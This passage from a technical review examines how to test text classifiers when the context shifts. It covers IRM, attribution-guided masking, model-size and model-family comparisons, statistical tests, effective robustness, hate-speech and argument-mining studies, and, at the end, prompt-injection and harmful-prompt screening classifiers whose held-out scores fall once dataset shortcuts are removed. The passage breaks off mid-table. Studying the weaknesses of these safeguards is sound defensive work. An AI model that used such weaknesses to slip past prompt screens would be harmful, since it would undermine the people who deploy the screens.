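| Film genre | Label | 0.812 | 0.790 | 0.147 | 0.728 |
| Film genre | Common cause | 0.740 | 0.718 | 0.622 | 0.691 |
| Film genre | Selection | 0.794 | 0.716 | 0.209 | 0.701 |

IRM had a smaller drop in all nine cases, mainly because its cross-context score was better. By this report's calculations, its lower null-context score accounts for 4% to 36% of the reduction in the drop.

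These gains are probably larger than a developer would see in practice. Few real cues reverse completely, and Grunenwald and colleagues chose λ by comparing accuracy on shifted data, which developers usually don't have. Their tuning results also conflict with the table. For cues with a common cause, ordinary training beat IRM at every value of λ on all three tasks, although they write that IRM consistently did better. The tuning runs averaged over several cue strengths, which may explain some of the difference.

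An experiment by Grunenwald and colleagues is closer to the case of "performances". They inserted actors' names into film reviews so that Morgan Freeman usually appeared with praise and Adam Sandler with criticism. With ordinary training, accuracy was 87.0% when the name agreed with the label and 57.4% when it didn't. With IRM at a high λ, accuracy was 72.6% and 67.1%. The gap shrank by 24.1 points, but 14.4 of those came from lower accuracy on reviews where the name agreed with the label. Accuracy on unaltered reviews also fell, from 75.9% to 71.6%. A lower λ slightly improved overall cross-context accuracy, from 73.9% to 74.5%, but the classifier kept most of its reliance on names.

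IRM did better with a cue that occurs naturally, the link between gender and profession in short biographies. When Grunenwald and colleagues reversed this link in the test set, average accuracy over ten pairs of professions was 43% with ordinary training and 79% with IRM. But for attorneys and paralegals IRM reached only 47%, which is worse than guessing.

IRM can reject a cue only if the cue's strength varies between environments. If crowd workers overuse "not" to the same extent in every part of an inference dataset, a classifier trained with IRM will still rely on the word as a cue, along with the meaning. Splitting the port city's newspaper by year wouldn't help with "Dock Square" either, if protests took place there every year. Grunenwald and colleagues report that earlier studies found little benefit from using naturally occurring environments, such as MNLI's genres.

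### Attribution-guided masking

Harkare, Suresh Babu and Kulkarni (2026), in *Attribution-Guided Masking for Robust Cross-Domain Sentiment Classification*, try to reduce reliance on particular words without anyone having to list them. During training, their method (AGM) does the following:

1. It calculates an importance score for each token by multiplying the model's final internal representation of the token by the gradient of the error.
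2. It flags roughly the top quarter of tokens in each text.
3. It adds a penalty equal to 0.1 times the average squared importance of the flagged tokens.
4. In the full version, it also replaces the flagged tokens with others that the model predicts, and penalises differences between the model's representations of the two texts if the predicted label is the same.

The third step does not separate spurious words from sound ones. In "The performances were excellent", AGM is at least as likely to flag "excellent" as "performances", and it would penalise "not" whenever the model relied on it heavily. It discourages strong reliance on any single word, which is closer to the statistical criterion than to the causal one. The importance scores are also uncertain, since a similar method did poorly at finding planted words in BERT when Bastings and colleagues tested it.

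Harkare and colleagues trained on three of four domains (film reviews, Amazon products, hotels and tweets) and tested on the fourth. Tweets were by far the hardest target. The table shows F1 averaged over eight runs.

| Method | Approach | Null context | Cross-context (tweets) | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DANN | Makes the domains hard to tell apart | 0.952 | 0.688 | 0.264 |
| DRO | Minimises error on the worst domain | 0.951 | 0.703 | 0.248 |
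| Fish | Aligns training updates across domains | 0.954 | 0.707 | 0.247 |
| AGM, full version | Penalises reliance on important tokens | 0.950 | 0.706 | 0.244 |
| IRM | Penalises unstable cues | 0.945 | 0.706 | 0.238 |

IRM has the smallest gap, but its cross-context score is no better than Fish's. Its gap is smaller than Fish's only because its null-context score is worse. AGM also has a smaller gap than Fish for the same reason, but by a much narrower margin. AGM's gap is smaller than DANN's almost entirely because AGM scores better on tweets. Harkare and colleagues say that IRM, DRO, Fish and AGM are too close to separate statistically.

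The gap is even less informative when Amazon reviews are the target. Harkare and colleagues define it as an absolute difference, and all five methods scored higher on Amazon than on their training domains, so a higher Amazon score makes the gap larger. AGM had the smallest gap, 0.021, and the lowest Amazon score, 0.935. DRO had the highest Amazon score, 0.944, with a gap of 0.033.

Two further comparisons should show whether the penalty itself helps. The first chose tokens at random instead of by importance. This widened the gap on tweets from 0.244 to 0.261, which is within the variation between runs, and Harkare and colleagues don't report which of the two scores changed. They never ran the second, which would train a plain RoBERTa on all three source domains together, so it's unclear whether AGM beats ordinary training on the same data. Their single-source results are not encouraging,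 because plain BERT trained only on Amazon reviews scored 0.720 on tweets, higher than any of the five methods. However, a developer couldn't have known in advance that Amazon was the best source.

Chew and colleagues achieved a much clearer improvement by limiting how far training can change the language model. They selected Amazon reviews so that "book" occurred only in positive ones and "movie" only in negative ones. An ordinary fine-tuned RoBERTa was 95.7% accurate on similarly selected reviews but only 53.3% accurate on unselected reviews containing either word. When they froze the language model and trained only a set of added inputs and the final layer, the scores were 94.2% and 92.9%. The drop shrank by 41.1 points, 39.6 of which came from higher accuracy on the unselected reviews. Freezing can only protect against links learned from the labelled data, so it wouldn't remove an association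 that "movie" had already acquired in pretraining.

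## Comparing model families

Claims such as "transformers are more robust than recurrent networks" are about model families, but a tester can only compare particular classifiers. These classifiers also differ in training data and settings, and chance affects every score, so a difference in their score drops may have little to do with model family.

### What to hold fixed

In a fair comparison, every classifier trains on the same labelled texts and reads the same amount of each text. Input length alone can determine which model ranks higher, as it did for ELMo and DistilBERT on the protest news.

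The tester should also tune each model with the same effort. Calderon and colleagues tried three learning rates and four batch sizes for their fine-tuned classifiers and kept the settings that did best on held-out text from the source domain. For a prompted language model, the wording of the prompt is a setting too. *Same Meaning, Different Scores* (2026) describes earlier experiments in which harmless-looking changes to wording, order or format affected scores and even the ranking of models. Trying twenty prompts for a language model but only one configuration of BERT therefore favours the language model.

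The pretraining corpus is the hardest thing to hold fixed. Li, Kumar and Pathak (2025), in *Generative Classifiers Avoid Shortcut Solutions*, avoided the problem by training every classifier from scratch. This isolates the method, but the results may not carry over to the pretrained models that most people use. A tester who can't train from scratch should present the result as a comparison of models together with their pretraining corpora.

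Researchers should not use the cross-context set to choose a configuration, because a cross-context score is supposed to estimate how a classifier does in a place for which its developer has no labels. Choosing the version with the highest cross-context score also tends to overstate performance. Suppose 18 versions of a model are equally good, and chance moves their cross-context scores with a standard deviation of 0.01. The best of the 18 will then score about 0.018 too high on average, which is more than the gap of 0.016 between DistilBERT and ELMo in Büyüköz's main comparison. A family with more versions in the study also has more chances to get a high score by luck.

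Choosing when to stop training carries the same risk. In most of Calderon and colleagues' experiments, average scores settled within a few passes through the training data, but the lowest cross-domain score kept fluctuating. A tester who stopped training when that score peaked would mostly be selecting a lucky fluctuation. To tune for robustness without biasing the test result, the tester can use a third context, for example by training on Indian news, choosing settings on Kenyan news and testing on Chinese news.

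### Variation between training runs

Two training runs of the same model can behave very differently in a new context even if their null-context scores are nearly equal. In *BERTs of a feather do not generalize together*, McCoy, Min and Linzen (2019) fine-tuned BERT 100 times on the inference dataset MNLI and tested every run on HANS, the challenge set for reliance on word overlap. The runs differed only in the order of the training examples and the random starting weights of the small classifier on top of BERT.

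| Test | Lowest run | Highest run | Mean | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNLI (null context) | 83.6% | 84.8% | 84% | under 0.5 points |
| HANS, lexical overlap rule works | 93% | 98% | 96% | 1 point |
| HANS, lexical overlap rule fails | 5% | 55% | 28% | 12 points |
| Swapped subject and object only | 0% | 66% | 19% | 17 points |

The sentences in the last row are a subset of those in the row above. The original HANS study reported 0% for BERT on these swapped sentences, which is the lowest of the 100 results and not typical of them.

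McCoy and colleagues think that training can produce many different models that fit MNLI equally well, and that small chance differences between runs determine which one results. This is plausible because few MNLI examples contradict the overlap rule, so a model that learns the rule and a model that partly avoids it get almost the same score on MNLI.

With a standard deviation of 12 points between runs, the difference between two five-run averages would have a standard error of about 7.6 points, so a 10-point lead could easily be chance. Making a 10-point lead twice its standard error would take about 12 runs of each model. Büyüköz's five runs were more adequate for the protest news, where scores varied much less between runs, though the gaps between models were also small.

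### Testing the difference between two drops

Even without variation between runs, a drop depends on which articles happen to be in the test sets. Suppose detectors A and B both label the same ten home articles and the same ten foreign ones, with these invented results:

| | Both right | Only A right | Only B right | Neither right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Null context | 7 | 2 | 0 | 1 |
| Cross-context | 3 | 1 | 4 | 2 |

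A's accuracy falls from 0.9 to 0.4, while B's stays at 0.7. The difference between the two drops is 0.5. For this difference, the randomisation test that Büyüköz used works as follows:

1. Toss a coin for each article, and swap A's and B's answers if it lands heads.
2. Calculate both drops again from the new answers, and subtract one from the other.
3. Repeat this several thousand times. The p-value is the share of repetitions with a difference at least as large as the real one, in either direction.

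With so few articles, one can calculate the p-value exactly. Swapping matters only for the seven articles that just one detector got right. Each of these moves the difference between the drops by 0.1, and six of the seven make A's drop look worse. Seven coin tosses have 128 possible outcomes, and 16 of them are at least as lopsided as six to one. The p-value is therefore 16/128, or 0.125, so a difference of 50 percentage points isn't significant here. With 100 articles in each set and the same proportions, the p-value would be far below 0.001.

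A paired bootstrap test instead simulates drawing new test sets. The tester draws ten articles at random from the ten home articles, allowing repeats, and does the same with the foreign ones. A's and B's answers to each article stay together. After thousands of rounds, the middle 95% of the differences between A's and B's drops forms a confidence interval. In this example the interval runs from 0 to 1.0, so the data are barely compatible with equal drops.

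The bootstrap suits the question better than the randomisation test, which assumes that the detectors are interchangeable. If A beats B by the same margin in both contexts, their drops are equal even though the detectors aren't interchangeable. However, the bootstrap is unreliable when a class has very few articles. For macro-F1, both tests require recalculating the whole score in every round.

Neither test covers variation between training runs, since both treat the trained classifiers as fixed. To include it, the tester can train each model several times and randomly draw both runs and articles in every bootstrap round. This gives a single interval, so the tester doesn't need to combine 25 separate p-values as Büyüköz did.

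### Effective robustness

A statistically solid difference in drops can still be misleading, because the size of a drop depends on the starting score. Miller, Taori and colleagues (2021) studied this relation in images in *Accuracy on the Line*. They trained over 3,000 models and tested each on familiar and shifted data. They then applied the probit transform, which turns an accuracy into a number of standard deviations on a bell curve, and plotted the two results against each other. An accuracy of 50% becomes 0, 84% becomes 1 and 97.7% becomes 2.

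In nine of ten pairs of datasets, a straight line fitted to the points explained at least 94% of the variation in shifted accuracy. Changing a model's settings, amount of training data or training time moved it along the line but not off it. Older methods such as nearest neighbours followed the same line as deep networks.

Effective robustness is a model's distance from this line:

effective robustness = cross-context score − the cross-context score that the line predicts from the null-context score

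This measure can reverse a ranking by raw drop. Suppose a line fitted to many earlier classifiers is

probit(cross) = 0.2 + 0.4 × probit(null)

and a tester compares two new ones:

| Classifier | Null context | Cross-context | Drop | Predicted cross-context | Effective robustness |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| X | 80% | 68% | 12 points | 70.4% | −2.4 points |
| Y | 95% | 82% | 13 points | 80.5% | +1.5 points |

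X has the smaller drop, but it did worse than expected for its starting score, while Y did better. Along this line, classifiers that start at 80% usually lose about 10 points, and those that start at 95% lose about 14.

The protest-news competition offers a rough example in text. For the six teams listed earlier, a straight line fitted to the raw macro-F1 scores on India and China explains 93% of the variation in the China scores. The line predicts a China score of 0.66 for the organisers' baseline, a support vector machine that scored 0.83 on India, but the baseline scored only 0.49. Two of the six teams used logistic regression, also a linear method, and both were within 0.015 of the line, so the baseline's poor result doesn't seem typical of linear models. However, six systems are very few, and the line fits weak systems poorly. It predicts only 0.15 for CIC-NLP, which scored 0.50.

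The reasons to doubt the line are stronger in text tasks. The 100 BERT runs differed by at most 1.2 points on MNLI but by 50 points on the misleading overlap examples, so no line based on the MNLI score could have predicted the results. Image tasks have exceptions too, such as tissue slides from a new hospital, where models with 95% accuracy on slides from their training hospitals scored anywhere from about 50% to 95%.

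The line may be more reliable for natural shifts than for challenge sets. *Whispers of Doubt Amidst Echoes of Triumph in NLP Robustness* (2023) examines 14 pairs of training and shifted test sets and reports that no fine-tuned model with over 90% accuracy on the standard test failed on the shifted one. Models for inference and reading comprehension still failed on a few challenge sets.

A good fit can still hide failures on part of the test set. Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues, in *Aggregation Hides Out-of-Distribution Generalization Failures from Spurious Correlations*, searched common benchmarks for groups of shifted examples on which models with higher in-distribution accuracy did worse. Some of these groups made up more than half of the shifted test set. Suppose one classifier has a null-context accuracy of 80% and a better one has 90%. On half of the foreign articles, the better classifier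 raises accuracy from 75% to 88%, but on the other half, where a familiar cue misleads the classifiers, accuracy falls from 50% to 45%. Overall cross-context accuracy still rises from 62.5% to 66.5%, so the plot would not show that the better classifier relies more on the cue. If the tester already suspects a cue, it is worth plotting the groups separately.

### Word-count models, recurrent networks and transformers

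The best-known comparison of older and newer families is by Hendrycks, Liu and colleagues (2020), in *Pretrained Transformers Improve Out-of-Distribution Robustness*. They tested thirteen models:

- a bag-of-words model, which ignores word order
- networks that start from fixed word embeddings and combine them by averaging, by a recurrent layer or by a convolutional one, which looks at short stretches of text
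- pretrained transformers, including BERT in two sizes, RoBERTa, ALBERT and DistilBERT

The seven datasets covered sentiment, inference, reading comprehension and sentence similarity. Hendrycks and colleagues either split a dataset by its labels, such as the type of food in restaurant reviews, or paired two similar datasets, such as short reviews by film critics and long ones by ordinary viewers. They tuned the older networks only on text from the training distribution.

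The transformers' scores often dropped much less. On sentence similarity, a recurrent network's score fell by more than 35%, while RoBERTa's rose slightly. A BERT model trained on telephone conversations from MNLI was 81.4% accurate on other telephone conversations, 82.3% on letters and 80.8% on face-to-face conversations.

Hendrycks and colleagues' film-review results support their view that the transformers were not simply better everywhere. After training on the long reviews, the models had similar null-context accuracies, but their accuracies on the critics' reviews differed more, and the transformers did best. This is evidence that the transformers had effective robustness as well as a smaller raw drop.

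The amount of pretraining text can't be the whole explanation either. BERT's pretraining text had roughly 3 billion tokens, whereas the text for GloVe, one of the sets of fixed word embeddings, had about 840 billion. The variety of the text or the training task may matter more, but the study doesn't separate their effects.

The families also differed in their confidence on unfamiliar text. Hendrycks and colleagues gave text from other datasets to sentiment classifiers trained on film reviews, and used low confidence to flag text as foreign. They set the threshold to catch 95% of the foreign texts. When those texts came from internet discussion groups, the older models also flagged nearly all ordinary film reviews. The transformers always did better than chance, but still often mistook one kind of text for the other. Developers therefore can't rely on low confidence to show that a classifier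 is handling text from outside its original context.

Within the transformer family, larger versions of BERT and ALBERT did not have smaller score drops. DistilBERT was less robust than BERT, and Hendrycks and colleagues warn that testing a compressed model only on text similar to its training data can hide this loss of robustness. Büyüköz's results match this on product reviews but not on protest news.

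### Model size

Calderon and colleagues reached a different conclusion about model size in 2023. Larger fine-tuned models in their experiments scored higher both in the domain they were trained on and in new domains, and they usually had smaller drops, especially in classification. The table gives average F1 over all pairs of domains, then the worst source drop and worst target drop for any pair. RoBERTa-base has 125 million parameters and RoBERTa-large has 355 million.

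| Task | Model | Same domain | New domain | Average drop | Worst source drop | Worst target drop |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sentiment | RoBERTa-base | 95.13 | 91.67 | 3.46 | 14.16 | 19.18 |
| Sentiment | RoBERTa-large | 95.76 | 92.79 | 2.97 | 13.92 | 19.82 |
| Inference | RoBERTa-base | 85.76 | 83.13 | 2.63 | 6.51 | 5.03 |
| Inference | RoBERTa-large | 89.29 | 87.81 | 1.48 | 4.83 | 2.89 |
| Question answering | DistilBERT | 55.89 | 55.15 | 0.75 | 9.49 | 6.44 |
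| Question answering | RoBERTa-base | 74.01 | 73.15 | 0.86 | 6.29 | 5.03 |
| Question answering | RoBERTa-large | 82.01 | 81.72 | 0.29 | 6.01 | 2.53 |

Larger model size helped clearly on inference but only a little on sentiment, where the larger model's worst target drop was slightly bigger than the smaller model's. On question answering, DistilBERT had a smaller average drop than RoBERTa-base but scored 18 points lower in both settings.

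Freezing RoBERTa-base's word embeddings during fine-tuning affected its worst target drop on sentiment more than using the larger model did. Calderon and colleagues found that freezing them reduced this drop from 19.18 to 12.99, with no loss in same-domain performance. On natural language inference, it slightly reduced the average drop but slightly increased the worst drops.

The two studies used different tasks and mostly different models, so they don't strictly contradict each other. Neither study fitted a line across many models, so larger models may have smaller drops mainly because they score higher on data from the training context.

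### Fine-tuned and prompted models

Calderon and colleagues also compared fine-tuned classifiers with language models given only four solved examples in the prompt. For the language models, a domain shift means that the examples come from one domain, such as book reviews, and the test text from another, such as airline reviews. The table shows average scores when the examples or training data come from the same domain as the test text, then when they come from a different one. To save money, the researchers limited this comparison to three domains per task, with 200 test texts from each.

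| Task | Best fine-tuned model | GPT-4 | GPT-3.5 | Llama 2 70B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sentiment | 95.5 → 91.7 | 95.2 → 94.7 | 92.1 → 92.9 | 94.1 → 93.9 |
| Inference | 91.0 → 89.0 | 87.0 → 86.0 | 72.9 → 71.7 | 56.6 → 56.3 |
| Aspect-based sentiment | 74.4 → 47.2 | 51.0 → 47.9 | 52.7 → 51.9 | 51.4 → 48.6 |
| Question answering | 83.7 → 83.5 | 71.0 → 71.1 | 60.1 → 59.7 | 36.6 → 36.0 |

The prompted models usually had smaller drops, as one would expect, since four examples can't fit a model to a domain as closely as thousands of training texts can. But a smaller drop often didn't mean a better score in the new domain. On inference, Llama 2 lost only 0.3 points but still scored nearly 33 points below the fine-tuned model there. On aspect-based sentiment, the fine-tuned model started well ahead of GPT-4 but lost 27.2 points, while GPT-4 lost 3.1, so their scores in the new domain were almost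 the same.

On sentiment in new domains, GPT-4 scored 94.7 and the fine-tuned model 91.7, the clearest result in favour of prompting among these four tasks. GPT-4's worst source drop was 11.0 points, compared with 9.6 for the fine-tuned model, but its worst target drop was 2.0, compared with 10.2 for the fine-tuned model. GPT-4's large source drop therefore came mostly from moving to a harder domain, not from being given examples from a domain other than the test domain.

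Adding more examples to the prompt usually raised scores in both settings but sometimes slightly increased the drop. GPT-3.5 often did worse with one example than with none, perhaps because it tended to copy that example's label.

These language models are all from 2023, and comparable results for newer ones across domains are scarce. The nearest recent work is *FLUKE*, in which Otmakhova, Truong and colleagues tested fine-tuned and prompted models on six tasks after making small changes to the test texts, from spelling to dialect and style. The effect of a change depended heavily on the task, and language models were still fragile under some changes. Models that reason before answering were less robust than others on some tasks. But *FLUKE* altered existing texts instead of testing models on new domains, so it doesn't update Calderon and colleagues' comparison.

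### Generative and discriminative classifiers

Families can also differ in how they arrive at a label. A discriminative classifier, such as logistic regression or a fine-tuned BERT, directly estimates P(y | x), the probability of a label given the text. A generative classifier instead learns how probable each text is within each class, P(x | y), and picks the class with the highest value of:

P(x | y) × P(y)

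Naive Bayes multiplies the prior odds of a class by how many times as likely each word is in that class as in the others. In the port city, Dock Square appears in 75% of protest articles and 2.5% of others, so the name is 30 times as likely in a protest article. Suppose an article about repaving the square also contains words about road works that are together ten times as likely in other news. If the prior odds of a protest are 1 to 4, the new odds are 1/4 × 30 × 1/10 = 0.75, or a 43% chance of a protest, so the classifier narrowly avoids a false alarm.

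A modern version uses a language model. Li and colleagues put a special token for the class at the start of each training text and trained the model to predict the words that follow. To classify a new text, the model runs once per class, each time adding up the log probabilities of all the words:

log P(x | y) = Σᵢ log P(xᵢ | x₁, …, xᵢ₋₁, y)

The answer is the class under which the text is most probable.

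Li and colleagues argue that generative classifiers avoid shortcuts. A discriminative classifier can use "Dock Square" to get most training articles right. Its error is then so low that it learns little else from further training, and it may just memorise the exceptions. A generative classifier has to predict every word, so it must also learn how protest articles describe marches and demands.

Their generative classifiers had the best accuracy on shifted data or in the worst group on all five benchmarks they tried. Four of these were image benchmarks. The only text benchmark was CivilComments, the collection of comments labelled for toxicity:

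| Classifier | Average accuracy | Worst-group accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Discriminative, ordinary training | 90.6% | 53.3% |
| Discriminative, equal sampling from each class | 90.1% | 58.1% |
| Generative | 79.8% | 61.4% |

The generative classifier's worst-group accuracy was 8.1 points higher, but it made more than twice as many errors overall. Part of the gain may come from a different threshold. This classifier does not account for how common each class is, so it probably labels more comments toxic than an ordinary classifier does when toxic comments are rare. That would raise accuracy on groups of toxic comments and lower it on the much larger number of harmless ones. Sampling both classes equally also raised the discriminative classifier's worst-group accuracy by 4.8 points, with almost no loss of overall accuracy.

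Kasa, Raavi and colleagues (2026), in *Generative vs Discriminative?*, dispute the claim for text. They first used artificial data containing a sound feature, a spurious feature that agreed with the label 90% of the time, and random noise. They trained a discriminative network with 17,410 parameters and a generative one with 18,440 in the same way. The discriminative network relied mostly on the sound feature, while the generative one relied more on the spurious feature, and its accuracy fell almost to chance as they added more noise. They explain that a generative classifier must model everything in the input, including the noise and the spurious feature, whereas a discriminative one can ignore whatever doesn't help it choose a label.

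They then had a language model rewrite film-review sentences in either youth slang or Shakespearean English without changing the sentiment. In the most extreme training set, 90% of positive sentences were in slang and 90% of negative ones were in Shakespearean English, while in the test set the style was random. GPT-2, used as a generative classifier, classified almost none of the worst group correctly, while BERT got about 27% right.

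Kasa and colleagues add that both models were about 90% accurate overall, but this can't refer to the same test set. If style is random and the two labels are about equally common, each combination makes up about a quarter of the sentences, so a model that fails on one whole combination can't score much above 75%.

Kasa and colleagues found that on CivilComments, the generative GPT-2 had lower worst-group accuracy than BERT at every size, with 0% for the smallest. Li and colleagues found the opposite on the same collection. The teams may disagree because they used different measures to choose which version of a model to keep. Li and colleagues used accuracy averaged equally over the two classes, which gives more weight to finding rare toxic comments than the measure Kasa and colleagues used, an F1 score weighted by class size. Kasa and colleagues also used only one random seed for their text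 experiments. In addition, BERT and GPT-2 differ in much more than how they compute a label.

A third design did better in their study. It puts the label after the text, trains the model to predict all the words and the label, and then uses only its prediction of the label. Medium and large GPT-2 models trained this way reached worst-group accuracies of 52.9% and 54.0%. This suggests that the generative classifier may do worse because it scores the whole text, rather than because it learns to predict words.

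The evidence doesn't support a general advantage for either generative or discriminative models on text. Of Büyüköz's two simplest models, Naive Bayes (generative) had a smaller score drop than the support vector machine (discriminative) on protest news but a larger one on reviews.

### Answers that change while accuracy stays the same

A model whose score doesn't drop may still give different answers in the new context. Zhang, Koyejo and Yang (2026), in *The Illusion of Robustness*, tested this by putting about 10,000 tokens of nonsense words before each question in four question-answering benchmarks. The extra text never changed the correct answer, and each question appeared both with and without it, so they could compare a model's answers to the same question.

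They asked each question 20 times without the extra text and 20 times with it, using ten different strings of made-up words. For question i, the change Δᵢ is the share of correct answers with the extra text minus the share without it. They report two measures besides the average change:

- Instability is the average size of the change, ignoring its direction: (1/N) Σ |Δᵢ|.
- Worst-tail degradation is the average loss among the 10% of questions that suffered most.

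Suppose one of ten questions falls from 90% correct to 40%, another rises from 30% to 80%, and the rest stay the same. The average change is zero, but instability is 10 points and worst-tail degradation is 50 points.

Random variation between answers would make both measures positive even if the extra text had no effect. To correct for this, Zhang and colleagues repeatedly drew two sets of answers from the runs without extra text, calculated the measures as if one set had come from the runs with extra text, and subtracted the average result. The table shows corrected figures for five of their eight models on MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge and reasoning.

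| Model | Accuracy without extra text | Average change | Instability | Worst-tail degradation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 80.2% | +0.3 | 2.4 | 10.0 |
| GPT-5.4 | 81.2% | −2.1 | 4.6 | 26.2 |
| GPT-4.1 | 78.0% | 0.0 | 4.3 | 19.7 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 79.0% | +0.2 | 4.8 | 15.9 |
| Mistral Large 3 | 74.9% | −3.6 | 8.3 | 47.3 |

GPT-4.1's overall accuracy didn't change, but its accuracy on the worst-affected questions fell by almost 20 points on average. The models also failed on different questions. On MMLU-Pro, the average correlation between two models' per-question changes was 0.00, so a tester can't use one model's results to predict which questions another model will do worse on.

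Even ten tokens of made-up words had some effect. Reasoning before answering reduced the effect. When Zhang and colleagues told GPT-4.1 to work through each problem, its instability on MMLU-Pro fell from 4.3 to 1.3 points and its worst-tail degradation fell from 19.7 to 6.4. More reasoning didn't always help further, and performance on some questions still dropped sharply. Training a model to follow instructions can increase worst-tail degradation. The instruction-trained version of Gemma 4 12B was 20 points more accurate than the base version on an older benchmark, but its worst-tail degradation was 40.7 points, compared with 24.5 for the base version.

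None of the four benchmarks is a text classification task, and made-up words are an unusual kind of context. But a tester could easily apply the same measures to a protest detector, for example by adding to each article the menus and advertisements that a faulty web converter leaves behind. The measures don't work for a move from Indian to Chinese news, because no article appears in both test sets.

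## Tests of moderation, safety and AI-text classifiers

Websites use text classifiers to find abusive posts, teachers use them to look for AI-written essays, and companies that run language models use them to screen prompts. Developers can't collect training texts from every place where people will use a classifier, so a cross-context score usually predicts its performance in use better than a null-context score does.

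### Abusive language

In 2019, two groups of researchers (Michael Wiegand et al. and Aymé Arango et al.) separately warned that popular abuse-detection datasets were biased in topic and author. If the abusive posts in a dataset come mostly from a few prolific people writing about a few subjects, a classifier can score well by recognising those people or subjects. A random split hides this because the same authors and topics end up in both the training and test sets.

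*Beyond Benchmarks* (2026), which covers hate speech in Bangla, reports that the language model BanglaBERT did well on benchmark datasets but much worse on implicit hate speech with sarcasm or emojis. It cites earlier research that attributes such failures to reliance on common keywords and one platform's slang. But sarcasm is hard to classify in any context, so the drop could also come from a harder test set.

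*PersonaHate* (2026) reports more encouraging results. Its detectors were trained on posts that language models wrote in the voices of invented personas, and they performed fairly steadily on four benchmarks. However, language models also wrote the posts in one of the four, so that benchmark is closer to the training data than the others.

The benchmarks also define abuse differently. Two of the four separate hate speech from merely offensive language, another has the classes "hate", "offensive" and "normal", and the last grades severity. As with petitions in the protest example, a difference in definition can lower a detector's score even if it uses no spurious cue. If any insult is labelled as abuse in the training data, but only attacks on groups are in the test data, every personal insult the detector flags is scored as a false alarm.

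*Toward Generalized Cross-Lingual Hateful Language Detection with Web-Scale Data* (2026) tries to make the labels in sixteen datasets comparable by merging "hate" and "offensive" into a single class. This works only for datasets that label the two separately. Twelve of the sixteen originally had just two classes, and if their annotators labeled personal insults "neutral", those insults stay outside the merged class. The paper therefore urges caution in comparing datasets.

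When a test set has finer classes, the tester should count the false alarms in each. If most are personal insults, the definition is the likely cause. If most are harmless posts that mention a religion, the detector is probably relying on a spurious cue.

Class proportions can also distort results. *The Cross-Domain Generalization Cost of Offensive Language Detection* (2026) uses a dataset in which only 11.8% of the English test posts are inoffensive, compared with 20.4% of the French and 27.3% of the Arabic. A classifier that labels every post "offensive" would have an F1 of 0.94 for that class in English and 0.84 in Arabic. The paper calls this imbalance decisive for how well detectors transfer between languages. With only three languages, though, the same ranking of languages could easily have another cause, such as the model's proficiency in each one.

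*When Does Hate Transfer?* (2026) trains a classifier on each of 14 languages, tests it on all the others, and compares the scores with those of classifiers trained on the test language. This comparison can show whether a low score comes from a hard language or a failure to transfer, but it cannot rule out differences in what annotators count as hate.

### Do models learn datasets or arguments?

Argument mining is the task of finding the sentences in which a writer makes an argument. Feger, Boland and Dietze (2025), in *Limited Generalizability in Argument Mining*, tested whether classifiers for this task work outside the dataset they were trained on. They took 17 English datasets, including medical abstracts, presidential debates and tweets, and drew 850 arguments and 850 other sentences from each, so differences in how common arguments are can't explain a drop in score.

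The researchers fine-tuned BERT, RoBERTa, DistilBERT and WRAP, a model with extra pretraining for argument detection, on each dataset and tested them on all 17. The best model for each dataset averaged a macro-F1 of 0.79 in the null context. Of the cross-context scores, 97% were below this average, 62% were below 0.65 and 8% were below 0.50, about what a coin toss would get. Even these scores are probably too high, because they are the best of four models and the researchers chose the settings using labelled data from the target dataset.

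In a second experiment, they trained on 16 datasets and tested on the one left out. They also repeated their tests after removing function words, linking words such as "because", and punctuation, which together make up about half of a typical sentence. For example, "Should governments spend more money on improving roads and highways?" became "governments spend money improving roads highways". The table gives the best macro-F1 of the four models for some datasets.

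| Dataset | Trained on the same dataset | Trained on the other 16 | Same dataset, content words only |
|---|---|---|---|
| AbstRCT (medical abstracts) | 0.89 | 0.74 | 0.87 |
| ArguminSci (computer graphics papers) | 0.84 | 0.59 | 0.79 |
| UKP (eight topics, mixed sources) | 0.79 | 0.70 | 0.78 |
| IAM (123 topics, mixed sources) | 0.76 | 0.73 | 0.71 |
| FinArg (company earnings calls) | 0.68 | 0.66 | 0.69 |
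| TACO (tweets) | 0.88 | 0.76 | 0.77 |
| AEC (online debates) | 0.96 | 0.57 | 0.59 |

The target drop is the difference between the first two columns. It is tiny for FinArg, which is simply a hard dataset, and large for ArguminSci.

AEC has the highest null-context score and the largest drop. Its labels depend on five markers: "so", "if", "but", "first" and "I agree that". A classifier can do well on AEC just by spotting these markers, but it scores badly once they are removed, and spotting them helps little elsewhere.

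On the other datasets, removing half the words lowered the best null-context score by only about 0.05 on average. The content words alone must therefore predict the label quite well, probably because the arguments in a dataset tend to be about different topics than its other sentences. But a model given the whole sentence may still use words like "because".

Feger and colleagues also found that removing these words barely changed the three ordinary models' averages over all pairs of datasets, which they see as a sign of shortcut learning. This is weaker evidence, because those averages were only 0.56 to 0.58 before the removal and had little room to fall.

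Removing the words lowered WRAP's score the most, by 0.05 on average, which suggests that it relied on them more. WRAP also had the highest average score over all pairs, at 0.61. Two of the three researchers created both WRAP and TACO, and WRAP's pretraining contrasts inference with information, the distinction that defines TACO's labels. In the leave-one-out experiment, WRAP led RoBERTa by 0.013 on average, but by only 0.007 without TACO.

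Differing definitions of an argument are again the main rival explanation for the score drops. Eleven of the 17 datasets label claims, but some define a claim as a stance on an issue and others as a conclusion. All the models missed arguments more often than they raised false alarms, as one would expect if many of the training datasets defined arguments more narrowly than the test datasets. The study therefore gives good evidence that the models learn features specific to their training datasets, but some of what they learn is how each dataset defines an argument, which is not a spurious cue.

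### Holding out whole datasets of prompts

Companies often put a classifier in front of a language model to catch harmful requests and prompt injections. A prompt injection is text, for example in an email or on a web page, that gives the model instructions its user never gave.

Fomin (2026), in *When Benchmarks Lie*, combined 18 datasets containing about 105,000 prompts and trained logistic regression classifiers on a language model's internal activations. With Llama 3.1 8B, the AUC was 0.996 when training and test prompts came from the same datasets, and 0.912 when Fomin held out one whole dataset at a time. Across the four language models in the main comparison, the gap ranged from 8.0 to 16.5 points.

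A random split overstates performance here because a prompt's source dataset nearly determines its label. Six of the datasets contain only malicious prompts and five contain only harmless ones. If every Enron email in the training data is harmless, a classifier can learn to label anything resembling an Enron email as harmless, and this shortcut raises its score on a random split. In a separate test, a classifier correctly identified a prompt's source dataset 96.6% of the time.

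The table shows accuracy for the six datasets that have their own test sets.

| Dataset | Other prompts from it in training | Whole dataset held out |
|---|---|---|
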